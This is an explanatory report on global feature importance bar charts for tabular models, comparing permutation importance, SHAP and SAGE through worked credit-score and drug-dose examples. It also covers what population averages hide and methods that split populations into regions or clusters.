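# Global feature importance charts as explanations for lay users: understanding, trust, and the effect of grouping features into categories

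## What a global feature importance chart shows and how its bars are computed

A global feature importance chart is a bar chart that ranks the inputs of a predictive model by how much the model depends on each of them across a whole population. Longer bars mark inputs that matter more. A lender that scores loan applications by computer might publish one with "missed payments" at the top, "income" in the middle and "years at current address" near the bottom. Almost anyone can see which bar is longest, but it is harder to say what the length measures, because several procedures can produce the bars, and they can rank the same model's inputs differently.

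### Models, features and explanations

In this report, a predictive model takes one row of a table and returns a number or a label. Each row describes a case, such as a loan applicant or a patient, and each column holds one kind of fact about the cases. Researchers call data in this form tabular. The columns that the model uses are its features. Developers fit the model to past rows for which they know the outcome, such as whether the applicant repaid or the patient died, and then run it on new rows to get predictions.

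A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so people can understand a small one by reading its weights. But Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, point out that even a linear model becomes unreadable once it has hundreds of features and complex interactions between them. Many models for tabular data are far more complex than that. For example, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, fitted a model of mortality risk to a US health survey. It adds up the results of 6,765 decision trees, each a small branching set of questions about a person's measurements. When a model is too large to read, developers use methods that summarise its behaviour.

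A local explanation accounts for one prediction, for example by showing how much two missed payments raised an applicant's score. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. *VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) describes global importance as a single value for each feature, showing which features are most influential on average, and warns that this overview can obscure what happens in individual cases. Molnar and colleagues divide global explanations into importance and effect. Importance, which is all the bar chart shows, ranks features by how relevant they are to the predictions. An effect describes how the prediction changes when a feature changes, for instance that risk climbs steeply once blood pressure passes a certain level.

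### The chart and its readers

The bar chart was already the usual way to display global importance for tree models when *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) proposed a richer plot to replace it. SHAP's *bar plot*, a documentation page for a widely used explanation library, shows a typical current version. Its example model uses census data to predict whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year in the 1990s. Given attributions for all 2,000 people in the sample, the software draws a global chart with one horizontal bar per feature, longest at the top, and a default limit of ten bars. Given a single person's row, the same command draws a similar-looking local chart that describes only that person, with their own values in gray beside the feature names.

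The first readers of importance charts are developers, who use them to check whether a model relies on a column that it should not, and use related plots to monitor a model once it is in use. In one test, Lundberg and colleagues swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data of a model that predicts how long hospital procedures take. The mistake was not visible in the model's overall error, but a plot of how much one room's feature contributed to the error over time showed when it began. Developers do not always choose a method carefully. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment by Krishna and colleagues in which practitioners from industry and science chose between explanation methods mostly on superficial grounds, such as the year of publication or whether the output matched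 their intuition.

People who had no part in building the model may then see the same chart, such as a caseworker who handles benefit claims, a clinician using a risk score, or an applicant who wants to know why the bank refused. Their questions differ from the developer's. The clinician wants to know about a particular patient, and the applicant wants to know about one refusal and perhaps what to do next, but a global chart has the same bars for everyone.

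### Permutation importance

One way to measure how much a model depends on a feature is to corrupt the feature's values and see how much worse the predictions become. Molnar and colleagues trace this idea to random forests, an early and popular kind of tree model. *Permutation feature importance*, a page in the user guide for the standard machine learning library scikit-learn, describes a procedure that runs roughly as follows.

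1. Take a table of cases with known outcomes, preferably cases that played no part in fitting the model, and compute the model's average error on them.
2. Shuffle the column of one feature, so that each row receives the value of some other row picked at random. Leave the other columns and the outcomes where they are.
3. Run the model, unchanged, on the altered table and compute the average error again.
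4. Subtract the original error from the new one. Repeat the shuffle a number of times and average the differences.
5. Put the column back and go on to the next feature.

In symbols, with f for the model, Y for the outcome, X for the features and L for the measure of error,

PIⱼ = E[ L(Y, f(X with column j shuffled)) ] − E[ L(Y, f(X)) ],

where E stands for the average over cases. Shuffling keeps the column's overall distribution intact (there are as many low incomes as before) and destroys its connection with everything else in the row. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, prefer to divide rather than subtract, so that a value of 2 means the error doubles and a value of 1 means that the model does not rely on the feature. They allow for the subtraction as well, and a perfect model requires it, since nobody can divide by an error of zero.

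The bars depend on which measure of error is chosen. In an example on scikit-learn's page, a simple model predicts an outcome for diabetes patients with an R² of 0.356, meaning it accounts for about 36% of the variation. With thirty shuffles per feature, the loss in R² is 0.204 for a measurement labelled s5, 0.176 for body mass index, 0.088 for blood pressure and 0.056 for sex. When error is measured in percentage terms instead, the effect of sex can no longer be distinguished from noise, and sex drops off the list.

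A feature can have a long bar even if it is uninformative by itself. Ewald and colleagues give the example of two fair coins and an outcome that equals 1 when exactly one of them lands heads. Knowing how one coin landed does not help predict the outcome unless the other is also known. A model that uses both coins can predict the outcome perfectly, but shuffling either coin's column reduces its predictions to guesswork, so both features receive a large importance.

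### Mean absolute SHAP

The other common procedure averages local explanations. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) used the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that divides a payout among players who earned it together. They treated the features as the players and the prediction as the payout, and named the resulting attributions SHAP values, for SHapley Additive exPlanations.

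To compute the SHAP values of one case, the method starts from the average prediction over the population, which is the best guess for a person about whom nothing is known. It then reveals the case's features one at a time, and each feature's contribution is the resulting change in the expected prediction. Because this change can depend on which features were revealed earlier, the method averages each feature's contributions over every possible order. Suppose a score gives 4 points to people with two warning signs and 0 to everyone else, and each sign is present in half the population, independently of the other. The average score is 1. For a person with both signs, revealing sign A first raises the expected score from 1 to 2, and revealing sign B then raises it from 2 to 4. In the opposite order, B contributes 1 and A contributes 2. Each sign's average contribution is therefore 1.5, and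 1 + 1.5 + 1.5 gives the person's actual score of 4.

The general formula for M features is

φⱼ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ],

where S runs over every set of features that leaves out j, |S| is the number of features in it, and v(S) is the expected prediction once the values in S are known. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in S come before j. Lundberg and Lee show that only this division satisfies three conditions together: the attributions and the average add up to the prediction; a missing feature receives nothing; and if the model changes so that a feature contributes more, or just as much, whatever the other inputs, its attribution does not fall. The cost of the exact calculation grows explosively with the number of features, so software usually approximates it. For tree models, Lundberg and colleagues later found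 a fast exact method.

A global bar needs one number per feature, and SHAP values come with one number per feature per case. Simply averaging them does not work, because pushes up and pushes down cancel. In a linear model with independent features they cancel completely and every bar has length zero. The usual chart therefore ignores the sign:

Importanceⱼ = (1/n) × Σ over cases i of |φⱼ for case i|.

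In a SHAP importance chart, each bar shows a feature's mean absolute SHAP value, in the units of the model's output. A bar of 0.5 means that the feature typically moves a prediction half a point up or down from the average. Permutation importance is instead measured in the units of the error. Ewald and colleagues distinguish SHAP summary plots from error-based measures because the SHAP formulas do not include the outcome Y.

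### One score, two rankings

A made-up credit score with two features shows the difference. The risk score is 5B + I, where B is 1 for the 4% of applicants with a past bankruptcy and 0 for the rest, and I is 1 for the 50% with a low income and 0 for the rest. The two features are independent. Then 48% of applicants have neither and score 0, 48% have only a low income and score 1, 2% have only a bankruptcy and score 5, and 2% have both and score 6. The average score is 0.7.

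For a linear model with independent features, a SHAP value is the feature's weight times the distance of its value from the average value. A bankruptcy therefore contributes 5 × (1 − 0.04) = 4.8 points, and the absence of one contributes 5 × (0 − 0.04) = −0.2. Low income contributes 0.5 and a higher income −0.5. An applicant with both problems has 0.7 + 4.8 + 0.5 = 6, as the score requires. To get the bars, drop the signs and average:

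- bankruptcy: 0.04 × 4.8 + 0.96 × 0.2 = 0.384
- low income: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5

Low income has the longer bar. Half of the bankruptcy bar, 0.192, comes from the 96% of applicants who never went bankrupt.

For permutation importance, suppose that the score predicts the outcome exactly, so the original error is zero, and that error is the squared difference between the two. Shuffling the bankruptcy column changes an applicant's entry only when either the applicant or the person whose entry they receive has a bankruptcy, but not both. This happens with probability 2 × 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0768. The score is then off by 5 points, or 25 after squaring, so the average error is 25 × 0.0768 = 1.92. Shuffling income changes the entry half the time and puts the score off by 1 point, so the average error is 0.5. The bankruptcy bar is now almost four times as long as the income bar.

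Both calculations are correct, but they weigh rare, large effects differently against common, small ones. Squaring the error gives more weight to the large effects. With absolute error instead, permutation importance is 5 × 0.0768 = 0.384 for bankruptcy and 0.5 for income, the same as the SHAP figures, so the disagreement in this example comes entirely from squaring.

SAGE (Shapley Additive Global importancE), a loss-based relative of SHAP, falls between SHAP and permutation importance. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) uses the Shapley rule to divide the model's predictive power among the features, rather than a single prediction. Predictive power is the reduction in average error compared with giving everyone the average prediction. SAGE therefore depends on the true outcomes, as permutation importance does, but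 it considers each feature alongside every possible set of the others, whereas permutation importance shuffles one feature and leaves all the others in place. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of local methods, places SAGE one level above the attributions for single predictions. In the credit example, giving everyone the average prediction of 0.7 produces an average squared error of 1.21. Knowing about bankruptcy removes 0.96 of that error, and knowing about income removes 0.25. These figures are half the permutation figures because shuffling a column supplies wrong values, while SAGE only withholds the right ones.

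| Measure | Bankruptcy | Low income | Longest bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.384 | 0.5 | Low income |
| Permutation importance, absolute error | 0.384 | 0.5 | Low income |
| Permutation importance, squared error | 1.92 | 0.5 | Bankruptcy |
| SAGE, squared error | 0.96 | 0.25 | Bankruptcy |

The ranking also depends on who is in the population. If the share of applicants with a bankruptcy rose slightly, to more than about 5.3%, bankruptcy would overtake income on the SHAP chart too, although the score would still be 5B + I. Gajewski and colleagues similarly criticise SHAP because even the attributions for a single case depend on the background data used in place of unknown features, so the explanation of one person's prediction can change when other people's data change.

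Real data produce similar disagreements. Ewald and colleagues fitted a random forest to 731 days of bicycle rentals and ranked its features twice, once by permutation importance and once by leaving out each feature in turn and refitting the model. Temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of the records were in the top six both times, but in a different order. Refitting measures only what a feature adds beyond the remaining features, whereas permutation importance can also be high for a feature that merely shares information with others. This shared information is the main technical difficulty with all these measures.

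### When features overlap

Features in real tables are rarely independent. Income is correlated with education, and last month's balance with this month's. Suppose the lender's table records low income twice, in columns I₁ and I₂ that always agree, and the fitted score is 5B + 0.5I₁ + 0.5I₂. Every applicant receives the same score as before, but on the SHAP chart the income bar of 0.5 splits into two bars of 0.25, and bankruptcy, still at 0.384, moves to the top. Under permutation importance with squared error, the two income columns get 0.125 each, for a total of 0.25, which is half of what the single column had.

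The loss occurs because, when one copy is shuffled, the model can still get most of the same information from the other. In an extreme case from scikit-learn's guide, the features in a breast cancer dataset overlap so heavily that a naive reader of the chart would conclude that none of them matters. *PFI, LOCO and Correlated Features*, a teaching chapter by the Munich statistics group SLDS-LMU, describes a model of heart attack risk in which a person's weight yesterday is the most important feature. If the person's weight today is added, the importance can split between the two, since some of the model's decision trees will use one column and some the other.

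Overlap between features can also inflate a bar. Ewald and colleagues construct a model that subtracts one feature from an identical copy of it, so that its prediction is always zero, for an outcome unrelated to either. Shuffling one copy stops the two from cancelling out, which raises the average squared error from 1 to 3 and gives that feature an importance of 2. They found a similar problem when they fitted an ordinary linear model with interactions to 7,000 simulated cases. The model was very accurate, with an R² above 0.99, but it contained the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂ for two nearly identical features that were unrelated to the outcome, and permutation importance marked both as relevant. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proves that the increase in error need not shrink to zero as the correlation between two features approaches 1.

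Shuffling has this effect because it creates cases that do not exist, such as a person who weighs 60 kilograms today but weighed 110 yesterday. The data used to fit the model contained no such cases, so its output for them is more or less arbitrary. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) argues that permutation-based tools mislead when flexible models are used with correlated features, as they often are in current practice.

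Shapley-based measures can give a bar to a feature the model does not use if it overlaps with one the model does use. Suppose the score is 5B + I₁, and the table also contains I₂, a duplicate of I₁ that is not in the formula. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP through conditional expectations. Under that definition, learning I₂ is as informative as learning I₁, so each gets 0.25. To make the calculation easier, they also allow an approximation that treats features as independent, which gives I₁ 0.5 and I₂ nothing. Software that reports SHAP values can follow either convention. Covert and colleagues accept that SAGE can give weight to features the model does not use and think this may sometimes be desirable. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) treats it as a defect, partly because nearly every feature then receives some importance and the list of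 important ones becomes unmanageable. Whether I₂ should have a bar depends on whether the chart is meant to describe the model's formula or the information in the data. For a reader who takes the chart as an account of what the system uses, a bar for an unused feature is wrong.

SHAP's bar plot has an option that marks this overlap by bracketing redundant features together. In the census example, it brackets relationship and marital status. Merging such features into one named category requires a separate calculation.

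### What a bar leaves out

A bar shows how much a feature matters to the model, but not whether it raises or lowers the prediction. If the lender's score were 5B − I, so that low income reduced the estimated risk, the SHAP bars would be the same. Lundberg and colleagues put a standard bar chart for their mortality model beside a plot with one dot for each person, placed by SHAP value and coloured by the feature's value. The dots show that the model assigns men a higher risk than women, which the bar for sex cannot show. A bar's length also combines how strongly a feature affects predictions with how many people it affects, so a short bar can hide a strong effect on a small group.

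The bars do not rank causes either. Molnar and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts tomorrow's weather from whether the ground is wet. This feature might well have the longest bar, because wet ground is a trace of today's weather, which influences tomorrow's. Watering the ground would still not bring rain. A chart is also limited as a guide to which features are informative, because it covers only one fitted model among many possible ones. Fisher and colleagues stress that several models can predict almost equally well while relying on different features. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2026) treats such conflicts as a current obstacle in biomedical research, where an arbitrary choice such as the random starting point of training can change the importances.

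A model that predicts poorly can still have long bars. The lender's SHAP bars would stay at 0.384 and 0.5 even if repayment had no connection with bankruptcy or income, because they are computed without using the outcome. The permutation bars would fall to zero, which could alert a careful reader. But charts often rescale every bar relative to the longest, so a model barely better than chance can produce the same chart as an excellent one. scikit-learn's guide also warns that a feature of low importance to a bad model could be very important to a good one, and advises checking the model's performance before computing importances.

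People look to these charts for reassurance that a model is fair, but a short or missing bar for race does not rule out that the model infers race from other columns, such as the applicant's neighbourhood. Fisher and colleagues studied a version of this problem in COMPAS, a proprietary score of the risk that a defendant will reoffend. They could not inspect the model, so they examined the whole range of models that reproduce its scores fairly well and asked how much any of these could rely on race, sex and possible stand-ins for them. They concluded that these are probably not the dominant factors in the score. This took much more work than reading a chart, and the finding covers only how much the score relies on these features. It leaves open whether the score errs more often for one group than for another, and whether a court should use a given feature at all.

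Finally, a refused applicant will want to know what would have changed the decision, which depends on a cutoff that the chart does not show. Suppose the lender refuses everyone who scores above 3. Applicants without a bankruptcy score 0 or 1 and those with one score 5 or 6, so income never changes the decision, even though it has the longer SHAP bar. If the cutoff is 0.5 instead, an applicant with a low income and no bankruptcy is refused because of income alone, while an applicant with both problems would still be refused with a higher income. The bars are identical under both cutoffs. Counterfactual explanations do address the applicant's question, using what-if statements such as "with a higher income, the bank would have approved this loan". They are local, and each has to start from one applicant's own row of data.

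## What averaging over a population hides

Every bar in a global feature importance chart comes from an average over a population. Aggregation bias is the mistake of applying such an average to individuals or subgroups that differ from it. *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (2026) traces the problem to a 1950 paper by Robinson. A relationship between the averages of voting districts need not hold among the people who live in them, and political scientists call the mistake of assuming that it does an ecological fallacy. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2019) describes a case in which the overall average was misleading. Graduate programmes at the University of California, Berkeley admitted a smaller share of women than of men overall, but within departments women did as well as men or slightly better. Women had applied more often to departments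 that admitted few applicants of either sex.

Writers on fairness also use "aggregation bias" for a fault in the model itself. In *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (2019), it arises when developers fit one model to groups for whom the same facts mean different things, such as diabetes patients of different ethnicities. Here the term refers only to a mistake people make when they read a summary of the model. They can make it even if the model treats every group correctly, and the average hides more when the model has learned how groups differ.

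Averaging can hide strong effects on a few people and effects that run in opposite directions for different people. It also makes the chart depend on who is in the population.

### Strong effects on a few people

In the credit example, a bankruptcy added almost five points to the scores of the 4% of applicants who had one, but its SHAP bar was shorter than the bar for low income. Lundberg and colleagues found the same pattern in their mortality model. Many medical test results had short bars because they hardly affected most people's predictions, but they strongly affected a few. These rare effects always raised the predicted risk. The researchers attributed this to there being many ways to die unusually early when a measurement is out of range and few ways to live unusually long. A clinician who skips the short bars could therefore miss the test result that matters most for a particular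 patient.

According to *beeswarm plot*, a page in SHAP's documentation about the plot with one dot per person, the default order emphasises broad average impact over rare, large impacts, and users can find the latter by sorting by the maximum instead. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues compared the usual ranking with three alternatives in *Summarize with Caution* (2021), all computed from the same SHAP values. The table applies their four summaries to the credit score. That score has only two features, so the last row counts how often each feature comes first, whereas Okeson and colleagues counted how often it was in the top three.

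| Summary of the SHAP values | How to compute it | Bankruptcy | Low income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute value | Average size, ignoring sign | 0.384 | 0.5 |
| Range | Largest value minus smallest | 5 | 1 |
| Typical range | 95th percentile minus 5th percentile | 0 | 1 |
| Frequency at the top | Share of people for whom the feature has the largest SHAP value, ignoring sign | 4% | 96% |

Only the range ranks bankruptcy first. The typical range misses it completely because fewer than 5% of applicants have a bankruptcy. Okeson and colleagues propose the typical range because a single extreme case or typing error can inflate the ordinary range. However, the typical range also discards any effect confined to a small enough group.

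They then ranked the features of two models. One used the Adult dataset, the census data in SHAP's own example, to predict whether a person had a high income. The other used NHANES, a US health survey, to predict the risk of death. Age came first in both models by mean absolute value. In the income model, capital gain came third with a mean of 0.73, but it was among the top three features for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours had a much lower mean, 0.43, but were in the top three for 34%. Capital loss ranked eighth by the mean but second by the range, because a few people had extreme losses. In the health model, red and white blood cell counts both had a large range, but only the white count also ranked high on the typical range. This suggests that the red count matters a lot for a few unusual people, and the white count for a larger group.

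### Effects that run in opposite directions

To see whether a feature raises or lowers predictions, people need an effect plot. The most common type is the partial dependence plot, which Friedman introduced in 2001. To draw one for income, a developer sets every applicant's income to the same low value, leaves the rest of each row alone, runs the model and averages the predictions. Repeating this for a series of higher incomes gives the points of a curve. In symbols, for n cases,

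PD(x) = (1/n) × Σ over cases i of f(x, the other features of case i).

In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) proposed plotting a separate line for each case instead of averaging over cases. Each line, which they call an individual conditional expectation curve, shows how the prediction for that case would change if only the plotted feature changed. The partial dependence curve is the average of these lines.

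Averaging can hide opposite effects. Suppose a model predicts a patient's benefit from a drug as f = x × z. Here x is the dose relative to a standard dose, spread evenly between −1 and 1, and z is a genetic marker that equals 1 for half the patients and −1 for the other half, independently of the dose. Each patient's individual curve is a straight line. Its slope is 1 for patients with z = 1, so a higher dose is better for them, and −1 for patients with z = −1, so a higher dose is worse. The two lines average to zero at every dose, so the partial dependence curve is flat, and a reader could conclude that the dose makes no difference to anyone.

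The SHAP bar avoids that error. Before the method reveals anything about a patient, the expected prediction is 0. It stays at 0 if only the dose is revealed, because the marker is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and if only the marker is revealed, because doses average zero. The feature revealed second is credited with the whole prediction, xz, so each feature's SHAP value, the average over the two orders, is xz/2. The size of x is 0.5 on average, so the mean absolute SHAP value is 0.25 for both the dose and the marker.

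The bar correctly shows that the dose matters, but it doesn't show that a higher dose helps half the patients and harms the rest. A different model, 0.5x + 0.25z, also gives both features a bar of 0.25, so its chart is identical to the first one. Under this model, however, a higher dose helps everyone. A patient cannot tell from the chart which of the two models the clinic is using.

Goldstein and colleagues showed that the problem also arises with a model fitted to data. They simulated 1,000 cases in which the outcome fell by 5 for each unit of one feature if a second feature was negative and rose by 5 otherwise. When they fitted an ensemble of decision trees, the partial dependence curve suggested no meaningful relationship, while the individual curves formed two crossing bundles. In data on house prices in Boston, the average curve for the age of the homes in a neighbourhood was almost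 flat, with perhaps a slight decline, but some of the individual curves rose. Colouring the curves by the number of rooms suggested that the relationship depended on the size of the homes. Greater age went with higher predicted prices in neighbourhoods with larger homes and lower predicted prices in those with smaller homes.

When the effect of one feature depends on the value of another, statisticians call this an interaction. An interaction can make the average misleading even if it doesn't reverse the effect. In Lundberg and colleagues' mortality model, a systolic blood pressure of 180 raised the predicted risk more for younger people than for older people. The gap in predicted risk between men and women also varied with age and was widest at about 60.

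### Who is in the population

In the credit example, a few more bankruptcies reordered the SHAP chart. When features interact, a change in the population can also change the slope of a partial dependence curve. Suppose the drug model stays the same but 90% of the patients have z = 1. The partial dependence curve for the dose, which was flat, now rises with a slope of 0.8, because 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. The SHAP bar for the dose grows from 0.25 to 0.41, and the bar for the marker shrinks to 0.09. A clinic using data from these patients would report that the dose is by far the more important feature and that a higher dose is better, although it would still be worse for one patient in ten.

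Individual explanations also change with the population, which Gajewski and colleagues criticized in SHAP. Take a patient with z = −1 and x = 1, whose prediction is −1 in both populations. In the balanced population, the SHAP values are −0.5 each for the dose and the marker. In the new population, they are −0.1 for the dose and −0.9 for the marker. The patient's marker value is now unusual, so SHAP attributes to it most of the difference between the patient's prediction and the average prediction.

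*Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) analyses models that use different features for different people. In its main example, the model adds up one pair of features if a switch is off and another pair if it is on. For a person whose switch is off, the second pair does not affect the prediction, but its features can still receive SHAP values, in proportion to the share of the population whose switch is on. If that share is half, such a feature gets a quarter of its full weight in the explanation. This happens because the method averages over different orders of revealing the features, including orders that reveal the feature before the switch. A bar that averages these SHAP values therefore includes values from predictions that the feature did not affect.

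The mix of people can change without anyone intending it. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* illustrates this with a study repeated on a new sample with more people from one subgroup. The overall upward trend almost disappears, although the trend within each subgroup is unchanged. The survey also describes an analysis of Reddit comments, whose average length fell over the years but rose among users who had joined in the same year.

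A model's data can also become outdated. Lundberg and colleagues simulated three years of use of their model, which predicts how long hospital procedures take. At first, information about atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, reduced the model's error. It gradually became less useful and eventually increased the error, because new technology and staffing had changed how long the treatment took. A single importance figure for the whole period would have combined the years when the feature reduced the error with the years when it increased it.

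### Four rankings in the hands of developers

In two rounds of interviews in the summer of 2020, Okeson and colleagues asked developers whether seeing several summaries of a model would help people understand it better. The first round covered how ten developers used explanation tools in fields such as medicine, finance and retail. All ten said they used the standard ranking by mean absolute value somewhere in their work, although the researchers had not designed the interviews around it. They used it to check that a model relied on sensible features, to decide which features to examine more closely, and to tell other people what the model had learned. But one called ranking features a "somewhat arbitrary way to do things", and some pointed out that the mean misses rare features with a large influence.

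Seven of the ten came back for a second interview of about an hour. Three, who worked with medical data, received the health model, and the other four the income model. Each developer first studied a page with the standard bar chart, a plot with one dot per person, and a scatter plot for every feature. They described what the model had learned, how they would explain it to a non-developer, and what they would do next to look for faults. Then they answered the same questions using a second page that added the three alternative rankings.

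When they had only the standard ranking, most of the developers based their explanations of the model on the few features at the top. The additional rankings made them doubt those explanations. "Now I'm a little confused," said one, who did not know which of the four charts to trust. Another said the charts had widened their "confidence intervals" for each feature's importance.

Five of the seven developers also investigated disagreements between the rankings, looking for features that ranked high on one chart and low on another. One noticed that capital gain ranked high by mean importance but not by how often it was among the top three features, and concluded that outliers were pulling up its average. Another followed up the frequency ranking and found people with a recorded diastolic blood pressure below 20, which is hardly possible in a living patient and probably meant the values were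 missing or mistyped. Three developers looked for features that ranked near the top on every chart, and felt more confident about those.

The main complaint was that the extra charts took time to explore. One developer said that people in industry often lack that time. The researchers note that participants were seeing the charts for the first time and might become faster with practice.

The study gives some reason to think that the standard chart makes people overconfident. The first page also included the plot with one dot per person, so the developers could already see the full distribution of effects, but they became less confident only after the new rankings condensed it. However, everyone saw the standard chart first, so some of the doubt could have come from answering the same questions twice. The researchers also did not score the answers, so the study cannot show whether the developers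 understood the model better or were only less sure of themselves. All seven participants were developers with experience of explanation tools, not lay users. If four rankings confused these developers, a loan applicant would probably find the rankings even harder to understand.

### Splitting the population into regions

Another repair is to divide the population into groups within which the average is accurate. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for this, called GADGET. Its version for partial dependence works roughly as follows.

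1. Draw the individual curves of each feature of interest, and shift each curve up or down so that its own average is zero. Curves that differ only in height now coincide, and any remaining differences come from interactions.
2. At each value of the feature, measure the squared distance between every individual curve and the average curve. The sum of these distances is the feature's heterogeneity, a measure of how badly the average represents the individuals.
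3. Try dividing the cases in two at every possible value of every candidate feature, for example into people below and above 30, and add up the heterogeneity within the two parts.
4. Keep the division that gives the lowest total.
5. Repeat within each part until further divisions bring little improvement or the parts become too small, and then draw a separate average curve for each region.

In the drug example, a single split on the genetic marker removes all the heterogeneity. The line rises in one region and falls in the other, and each line describes every patient in its region exactly. But SHAP bar charts for the two regions would be identical, with a bar of 0.5 for the dose and zero for the marker, even though one group should want a higher dose and the other a lower one.

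Herbinger and colleagues applied the method to a model they had fitted to the COMPAS risk categories of 3,373 defendants. On average, predicted risk fell with age. Splitting by age and then by number of prior crimes produced four regions and removed 86% of the heterogeneity. Predicted risk dropped quickly with age and stayed low after about 32 for people with few prior crimes, but it fell only slowly for those with more than four. Differences by ethnicity and gender also varied between regions, so an average could hide where they were largest.

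The method is less dependable when features are correlated. Partial dependence has the same weakness as shuffling, since it uses combinations of feature values that do not occur in the data. In simulations with a neural network and two features correlated at 0.9, the version based on partial dependence chose the wrong feature for its first split in 30% of runs, while a version based on accumulated local effects always chose the right one. That technique measures how predictions change over each small interval of a feature, using only cases whose values lie in that interval, and then adds up the changes. Herbinger and colleagues also caution that GADGET needs groups of reasonable size with similar effects, and that different models fitted to the same data can yield different regions.

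Developers can also keep the average over the whole population and report how much individual effects vary around it. *RHALE* (Gkolemis, Dalamagas and colleagues, 2023) reports the standard deviation of the individual effects alongside each average effect. In Goldstein and colleagues' simulated data, slopes of 5 and −5 average to 0, and the standard deviation of 5 shows that individual slopes differ from that average. However, the feature that determines which slope applies has an average effect and a standard deviation of zero, and *RHALE* concludes that it is unrelated to the output. Yet moving that feature across its threshold can change the prediction by several points. The method misses this because it measures slopes, and the model's response to that feature is flat except for a sudden jump at the threshold.

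Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues (2024) combine several of these ideas in *Effector*, a software package that plots each feature's importance against its heterogeneity so that users can see which averages to distrust. They demonstrate it on a neural network that predicts hourly bicycle rentals from the time and the weather. Hour of the day was the most important feature, with an importance of 122 rentals and a heterogeneity of 96. Its average curve hid two patterns. The model predicted peaks at commuting times on working days and a single peak for leisure rides on other days. One average curve per feature reproduced 70.3% of the variation in the model's predictions, and adding separate curves for subgroups where useful raised this to 90.2%.

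Effector's importance score measures how much the average curve varies, which is different from what the SHAP bar shows. The dose in the drug example would therefore have zero importance and high heterogeneity, and a reader who looked only at the importance scores would dismiss it.

### Explaining clusters of cases

Amoukou and Brunel instead group people for whom the same features matter. They fit the model with all features, refit it with each feature left out in turn, and record how much worse each person's prediction becomes. This gives each person a list of feature importances. A standard clustering algorithm then groups people with similar lists, and the average list in each cluster serves as the explanation for its members. A new person is assigned to the cluster whose members they most resemble.

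They tested the method on simulated models where they knew which features affected each prediction. In the example with a switch, the clusters' explanations identified the right features 97% of the time, compared with 50% for a global ranking made with the same measure. A global ranking cannot do much better, because it is the same for every case and each pair of features matters in only half of them. In a model with more complicated interactions, the figures were 67% and 50%.

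The method fails on the drug example, which Amoukou and Brunel discuss in slightly different notation. Removing the dose and removing the marker hurt the prediction equally, and by the same amount in both groups of patients. Because these importance scores omit direction, patients whom a higher dose helps have the same lists as patients whom it harms even before anyone draws a chart, and no clustering algorithm can separate them. Amoukou and Brunel's remedy is to add the signed change in the prediction to each list.

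*Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations* (Natesan Ramamurthy, Vinzamuri and colleagues, 2020) presents MAME, a method that arranges explanations in a tree. At the bottom, each case has its own explanation, a small linear model that approximates the full model for similar cases. MAME then penalizes differences between the explanations of related cases and gradually increases the penalty, so the explanations merge into larger and larger clusters until a single global explanation remains at the top. A reader can choose a level in between. For a model of pump failures at 2,500 oil wells, an expert looked at the level with four clusters and found that two of them made sense. Both contained mostly the same type of pump, but one consisted of pumps from two manufacturers known for better production. The expert said that this increased their trust in the model.

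Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues also tested cluster explanations on 30 data scientists who had no expertise in lending. The participants played loan officers and saw a display that divided applicants into four clusters. It showed which features raised or lowered the predicted chance of repayment in each cluster, the average prediction for each cluster, and a bar chart of overall importance. For each of ten applicants, participants chose the cluster the applicant most resembled and guessed the model's prediction. Ten participants saw clusters made by MAME, and two other groups of ten saw clusters from competing methods. The MAME group chose the right cluster about seven times out of ten, while the other groups did so fewer than three times out of ten, which is close to chance. The MAME group's guesses of the repayment probability were also closer to the model's predictions, with a mean squared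 error of about 0.036, or a typical error of 19 percentage points.

This is evidence that people can use a cluster explanation to predict a model's output if the clusters are good. No group received an ordinary global chart alone, so the study did not test whether clusters work better than one. The display also gave the average prediction for each cluster, so participants who found the right cluster could use that average as a reasonable guess. Like the developers in Okeson and colleagues' study, these participants worked with data for a living.

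### The case for the average

Defenders of the standard chart can argue that some summary is necessary, because a model may have hundreds or thousands of features and nobody can inspect a plot of individual curves for each one. Okeson and colleagues accept that this is why developers use summary statistics. The repairs reduce the work but do not remove it. Herbinger and colleagues applied theirs to a spam filter with 57 features. After two rounds of screening, 12 features remained whose interactions seemed worth studying, and the method then divided the emails into five regions. A reader would still have 12 plots to examine, with up to five curves in each.

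An average can also be exactly right. Goldstein and colleagues show that if a feature does not interact with any other, its individual curves are parallel, so the average curve has the same shape as each of them. In the credit score 5B + I, for example, a low income adds one point to every applicant's score, whatever else is in the application, so the average effect of a low income is also its effect on each applicant.

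Many features of real models have nearly the same effect across the population. When Herbinger and colleagues tested the ten features of a bicycle rental model for interactions, only hour of the day and working day showed clear signs of them. In the demonstration of Effector, the single average curves reproduced most of the variation in the predictions, and the second most important feature, the year, did not need separate curves for subgroups. For such features, dividing the population would add charts but little information.

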